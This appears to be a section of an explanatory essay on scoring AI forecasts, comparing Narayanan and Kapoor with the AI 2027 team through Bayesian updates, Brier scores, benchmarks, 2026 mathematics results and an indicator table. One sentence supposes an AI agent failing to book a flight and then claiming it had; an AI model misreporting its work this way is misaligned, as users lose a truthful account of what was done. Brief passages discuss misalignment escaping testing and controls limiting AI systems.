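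Both teams consider alignment unsolved, expect some misalignment to escape testing, and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about how much safety depends on alignment research. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls, such as limits on what a system may do, will provide much of the protection. *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as systems become superhuman, so it treats alignment research as essential. Funding both alignment research and other controls would be useful whichever team is right.

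The teams want governments to hire people who understand AI and can follow its progress and spread. Governments need that knowledge to regulate AI as an ordinary industry, and would need it far more urgently if AI stopped being one. The teams even agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, although they don't recommend forcing it into everything. Wider use brings the benefits that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and gives defenders practice with the tools that attackers will use. This is the least secure item on the list, because wider use also gives a misaligned system more places to do harm. It is consistent with the other items only if the limits on critical systems hold.

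Lastly, both teams want governments to watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, but they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. Companies would lose some commercial secrecy through disclosure, but the public would get a better picture of an important industry even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. If they are wrong, disclosure may be the only way for anyone outside the company to learn of the progress in time to respond.

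## Score the forecasts and revise the weights

The planner in the last section gave a 28% chance of a switch to the second regime by the end of 2030, and a 12.8% chance that labour force participation will be below 59% by then. Both numbers should change as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule tells the planner by how much:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if a switch is coming}}{\text{chance of the evidence if it isn't}}$$

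The old odds are 28.4% divided by 71.6%, or 0.40. Suppose the planner decides to watch whether AI agents, working without human help, write AI research papers that expert reviewers accept before the end of 2027. The planner gives this a 60% chance if a switch is coming by 2030 and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the agents succeed, the odds triple to about 1.2, which is a 54% chance of a switch. The outcome forecast becomes

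$$0.543 \times 40\% + 0.457 \times 2\% \approx 22.6\%$$

The 40% and the 2% stay the same, because the papers are evidence about which regime is coming, not about how workers would fare in either. In the version that allows for a late switch, the forecast rises from about 7% to about 12%.

If the agents fail, the planner has to lower the forecast. Failure has a 40% chance if a switch is coming and an 80% chance otherwise, so it halves the odds of a switch. The chance of a switch falls to 17% and the outcome forecast to 8.3%. People who say in advance what would confirm their view often leave out how much a failure should lower their confidence, so their confidence can only rise.

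### Choosing an indicator

An indicator is useful if it is much more likely under one regime than the other. New records on AI benchmarks mostly fail this test. In a joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark that the developers of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 had cited. Suppose this has a 95% chance of happening if a switch is coming and a 90% chance if it isn't. If it happened, the planner's probability of a switch would rise from 28.4% to only 29.5%. An unexpected stall in scores would be much stronger evidence, because it would halve the odds of a switch.

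The teams disagree about what a high benchmark score implies. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system could fix every bug in a benchmark and still be unable to replace software engineers, and they expect humans to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that a gap exists between benchmarks and real work but treats it as smaller, especially for tests of AI research. So it would be more informative to look at what happens to the work in the two or three years after AI masters the benchmark than to look at the score itself.

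An indicator also has to change early. Participation in 2030 will distinguish the regimes quite well, but the planner needs the forecast four years before then.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will run more useful tests. Kapoor and colleagues say most evaluations of AI's progress towards self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved quickly, and they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, agents running on leading models tried to do AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. The team plans to repeat the trials with better models. They have a stake in the result because their theory predicts slow progress on open-ended work, but a run of accepted papers would be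 strong evidence against that theory.

### The mathematics of 2026

Both teams expected that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and that AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". Events in mathematics tested the second expectation within a year.

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Kai Williams (2026) recounts how quickly the results came. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly famous problem. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. A month later, it released 706 significant results at once, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop".

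On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted it. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

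These results are new, but the Erdős result fits the word "independently" better than the Riemann proof does. OpenAI credited the Erdős solution to a language model. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that he had found the Riemann proof "working with Claude", and Alpöge is an expert who could have guided the work. People had posed both problems, but human mathematicians also spend much of their time on questions that someone else asked.

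The Riemann proof is less clearly a discovery in the fullest sense, because nobody yet understands it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mathematicians will spend months finding out whether this one contains either. If it does, it will be hard to deny that AI can produce deep ideas as well as very long calculations.

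Narayanan and Kapoor can best defend their expectation by pointing to the word "science". Their original essay argued that some of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people and organisations, such as drug trials, which society won't let AI developers speed up freely. Mathematics needs no experiments. Since the joint statement doesn't define "science", it is fair to score both teams as wrong about mathematics, with more than two years left in the forecast period, and to leave the question open for the experimental sciences.

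It's unclear how much this should change the chance of a switch. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and said that people had named it in advance. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does include a story about an AI system that turns the solar system into computers to solve the problem. But the story illustrated what a badly chosen goal might lead to, and didn't forecast that only a dangerous system could find a proof. Claude also needed far less computing power than the system in the story. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so AI might solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

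Both teams shared the expectation, so its failure doesn't automatically favour either. But *AI 2027* had agreed to it "only barely", so a planner might reasonably judge the year's mathematics 1.5 times as likely if a switch is coming as if one isn't. The last section treated METR's finding about Anthropic as twice as likely in that case. Multiplying the two factors gives three, which again raises the chance of a switch from 28% to 54%. But the same improvements in AI models probably contributed to both results, so anyone who already knew METR's finding should have found the mathematics less surprising. If that lowers the factor for the mathematics from 1.5 to 1.2, the chance is 49%.

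### Benchmarks and a flight to Paris

The expectation about benchmarks is on course. The teams' list included SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 81%, below the 88% that forecasters had predicted in a survey. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure the longest time horizons, which also suggests that AI is outgrowing existing tests.

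Both teams also wrote that they wouldn't be very surprised if, even at the end of 2029, AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They wrote that a travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident, while an AI system might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then claim that it had.

There is much less evidence on this than on mathematics. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI advertised its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip. Such agents turned out to be unreliable, and few people used them. That was more than a year ago, and agents have improved a great deal since.

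A proper test would have to be large, because the disagreement is about rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of bookings, a tester needs about 300 bookings in a row without a failure. To show that it fails on fewer than 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000. One successful flight booking in a demonstration is almost no evidence that the failure rate is this low.

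If agents became as reliable as a good travel agent in 2027, that would favour the *AI 2027* team, who thought agents' reliability problems would plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

### The changing dates of *AI 2027*

When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower. Some readers still took it as a prediction that everything in it would happen on schedule. The median dates for strong AGI at publication were 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2031 for Eli Lifland and 2031 for Thomas Larsen. By November 2025, they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively.

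AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August 2026 the team shortened its forecasts slightly again.

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this roughly as a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The last section's 35% to 65% chance of full white-collar automation before 2028 comes from the same update. A year earlier, Lifland's median for strong AGI had been 2035.

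Revising a date in both directions is a better sign than always moving it later, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it immediately. The size of these revisions is more worrying, since it suggests that the earlier forecasts were too confident or that the latest one relies too much on a single report.

Some of the apparent movement in the forecasts between 2025 and 2026 may also come from changed definitions and assumptions. In August, Lifland and colleagues decided to assume in future forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Their earlier published notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown, but some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none.

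One of the methods behind the November forecast applies Bayes' rule to simulated futures. The team used a computer model to simulate many possible futures and kept only those in which AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, as METR's figures implied. In the median remaining future, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. Fewer than 4% of futures had reached that speed-up even in the most aggressive version of the model, so the result depends on the model's extreme cases. It would be misleading if METR's estimate were too high or the model were wrong. When the team also required the futures to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

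### How the authors graded the scenario

The AI Futures Project has compared its *AI 2027* scenario with events more carefully than most forecasters check their forecasts. For each measurable prediction, it estimated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario. In February 2026 it put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was expected. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October 2025, while the scenario's leading company reached that value in June.

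The authors averaged the results across categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. Averaging the predictions individually would have given 75%, or 84% with the median.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the prediction most important to the scenario had done worst. The authors themselves estimated that AI had sped up AI research by only 17% as much as they had predicted, and the 65% came mostly from measures like benchmark scores and data centre construction. One author replied that AI companies' revenue, which is harder to dismiss as an artificial measure, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. If METR's later report is right, the speed-up in AI research is now five months ahead of the scenario, though a few months earlier it was the item furthest behind.

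In August the team raised its overall estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace. Part of that increase may not be real, because they had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, when progress had been disappointing. They also admitted some clear misses. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and works hard to obtain computing power, but the team saw no sign of this. The scenario also had the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the February grading put the lead at no more than two months.

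Grading by pace is lenient towards misses like these because it assumes that events are following the scenario's path and measures only how quickly. A score of 75% makes sense for progress on a benchmark, but not for something that either happens or doesn't, such as China merging its laboratories. The grades are good evidence that the team understood the technical trends, but much weaker evidence that the scenario's politics are right.

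### What the panels expected

Surveys with exact questions are easier to score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, who make forecasts about AI every month. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, chosen for their records in earlier geopolitical tournaments, and a large sample of the public.

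LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 of the experts in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040 and, as Victoria Bazir reports, a 20% chance by 2030. AI did so about a year after the survey.

A common way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 60% forecast scores 0.16, which is reasonably good, but the 20% forecast scores 0.64. In a later wave, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. The Riemann proof gives that forecast a score of 0.81.

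One bad score doesn't prove much, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but this error fits a pattern. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored an older tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, and both groups underestimated AI progress. A planner who relies on such panels should therefore raise the panels' estimates of AI's technical progress somewhat.

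We can also use the panel's forecasts to revise the weight given to different forecasters. On the 2040 question, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave about an 81% chance and the most sceptical quarter about 30%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the optimists by 81 to 30, or 73% to 27%. The new weights apply to questions about mathematics and perhaps other checkable work, but it would be a mistake to use them for questions about jobs.

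The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024, which requires growth of about 27% a year. The survey figure was slightly ahead of that path in May 2026, at 6.3%, but well behind it in August, at 5.3%. So the same panel expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but was roughly right about work, or expected change a little too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's separation of capability from diffusion would lead us to expect this pattern, though a self-accelerating process could also look like this at an early stage.

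Readers need to check what question a panel answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because it had treated one set of answers as the experts' own probabilities for different speeds of AI progress. The question had asked the experts to predict how the panel would later judge that progress. Someone who is 70% sure that progress will be slow may predict that nearly the whole panel will call it slow, so the two numbers can differ widely.

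### AI forecasters against human ones

The original essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute site predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. That prediction is now close to a decisive test. In mid-2025, a team of the best AI forecasters trailed ten professional humans by 20 points per question in a quarterly contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual AI forecaster.

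Other contests give a similar result. The forecaster de Neufville had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he changed his mind after AI agents reached approximate parity with skilled forecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. Alexander (2026) goes slightly further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. He also helped write *AI 2027*, so he has some stake in the answer.

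Parity is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor believe trained humans are already close to the limit, in which case AI could catch up with them and then stop. The next few seasons should be more informative than the last few. If the gap stays near zero while models improve greatly at other tasks, the idea of a limit will look much stronger, but a clear and repeated lead for AI would refute it.

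Alexander points out that researchers don't yet know how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A two-regime forecast depends on such questions, including how many people would leave the labour force if a switch occurred, so an AI forecaster's success on ordinary questions is not yet a reason to let it supply the planner's 40%.

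### Forecasts that nobody can score

Much of the joint statement can't be scored because it gives no probabilities. The authors wrote it was "possible" for AI to master the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and none of them would be "that surprised" if AI couldn't book a flight in 2029. No outcome would prove either claim wrong. They agreed AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet, but admitted this was hard to make precise.

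A forecast that uses the word "probably" is hard to score because the word covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose someone says that an event probably won't happen, and it does. If "probably" meant 51%, the Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If it meant 95%, the score is 0.90. The teams' expectation about independent discovery in 2029 was of this kind, so we can say that it failed in mathematics but not how badly.

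Forecasts with wide time ranges can take years to refute. In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expected a loop of recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, or between 2027 and 2035. The absence of such a loop will not refute the claim until that period ends.

An outsider can sometimes make a vague forecast precise enough to score. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined "powerful AI" more exactly, described the intermediate progress it would require, and gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. If the date passes without such a system, the 6% forecast will score 0.004, while a 70% forecast would score 0.49. This only works if people accept the definition before they know the result.

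### What to watch

A planner could use the indicators below to update the chance of a switch twice a year. The list includes benchmarks as an example of an uninformative indicator. Several of the others would probably move together, so the planner shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios as if each were independent evidence.

| Indicator | If AI stays a normal technology | If a switch is near | Reading in December 2026 |
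|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmarks | AI masters nearly all of them by about 2028 | The same | On course, so almost no evidence either way |
| AI research papers written by agents alone | Expert reviewers keep rejecting them | Reviewers regularly accept them by about the end of 2027 | Rejected in the first trials by Kapoor and colleagues |
| Pace of research inside AI companies | The speed-up levels off | The speed-up keeps growing | About twice the old pace at Anthropic, by METR's uncertain estimate |
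| Discoveries without close human guidance | Mostly in mathematics and other checkable fields | Also in fields that need experiments | Achieved in mathematics; open elsewhere |
| Forecasting contests | AI draws level with trained humans and stays there | AI takes a clear and lasting lead | A statistical tie |
| Routine tasks, such as booking flights | Occasional serious failures continue past 2029 | Failures become as rare as a good travel agent's within a few years | Unreliable in 2025; little evidence since |
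| Share of American work hours that involve AI | Gradual growth, to somewhere near 18% by 2030 | Growth far above that path, or agents replacing the hours altogether | 5.3% in August, below the path |
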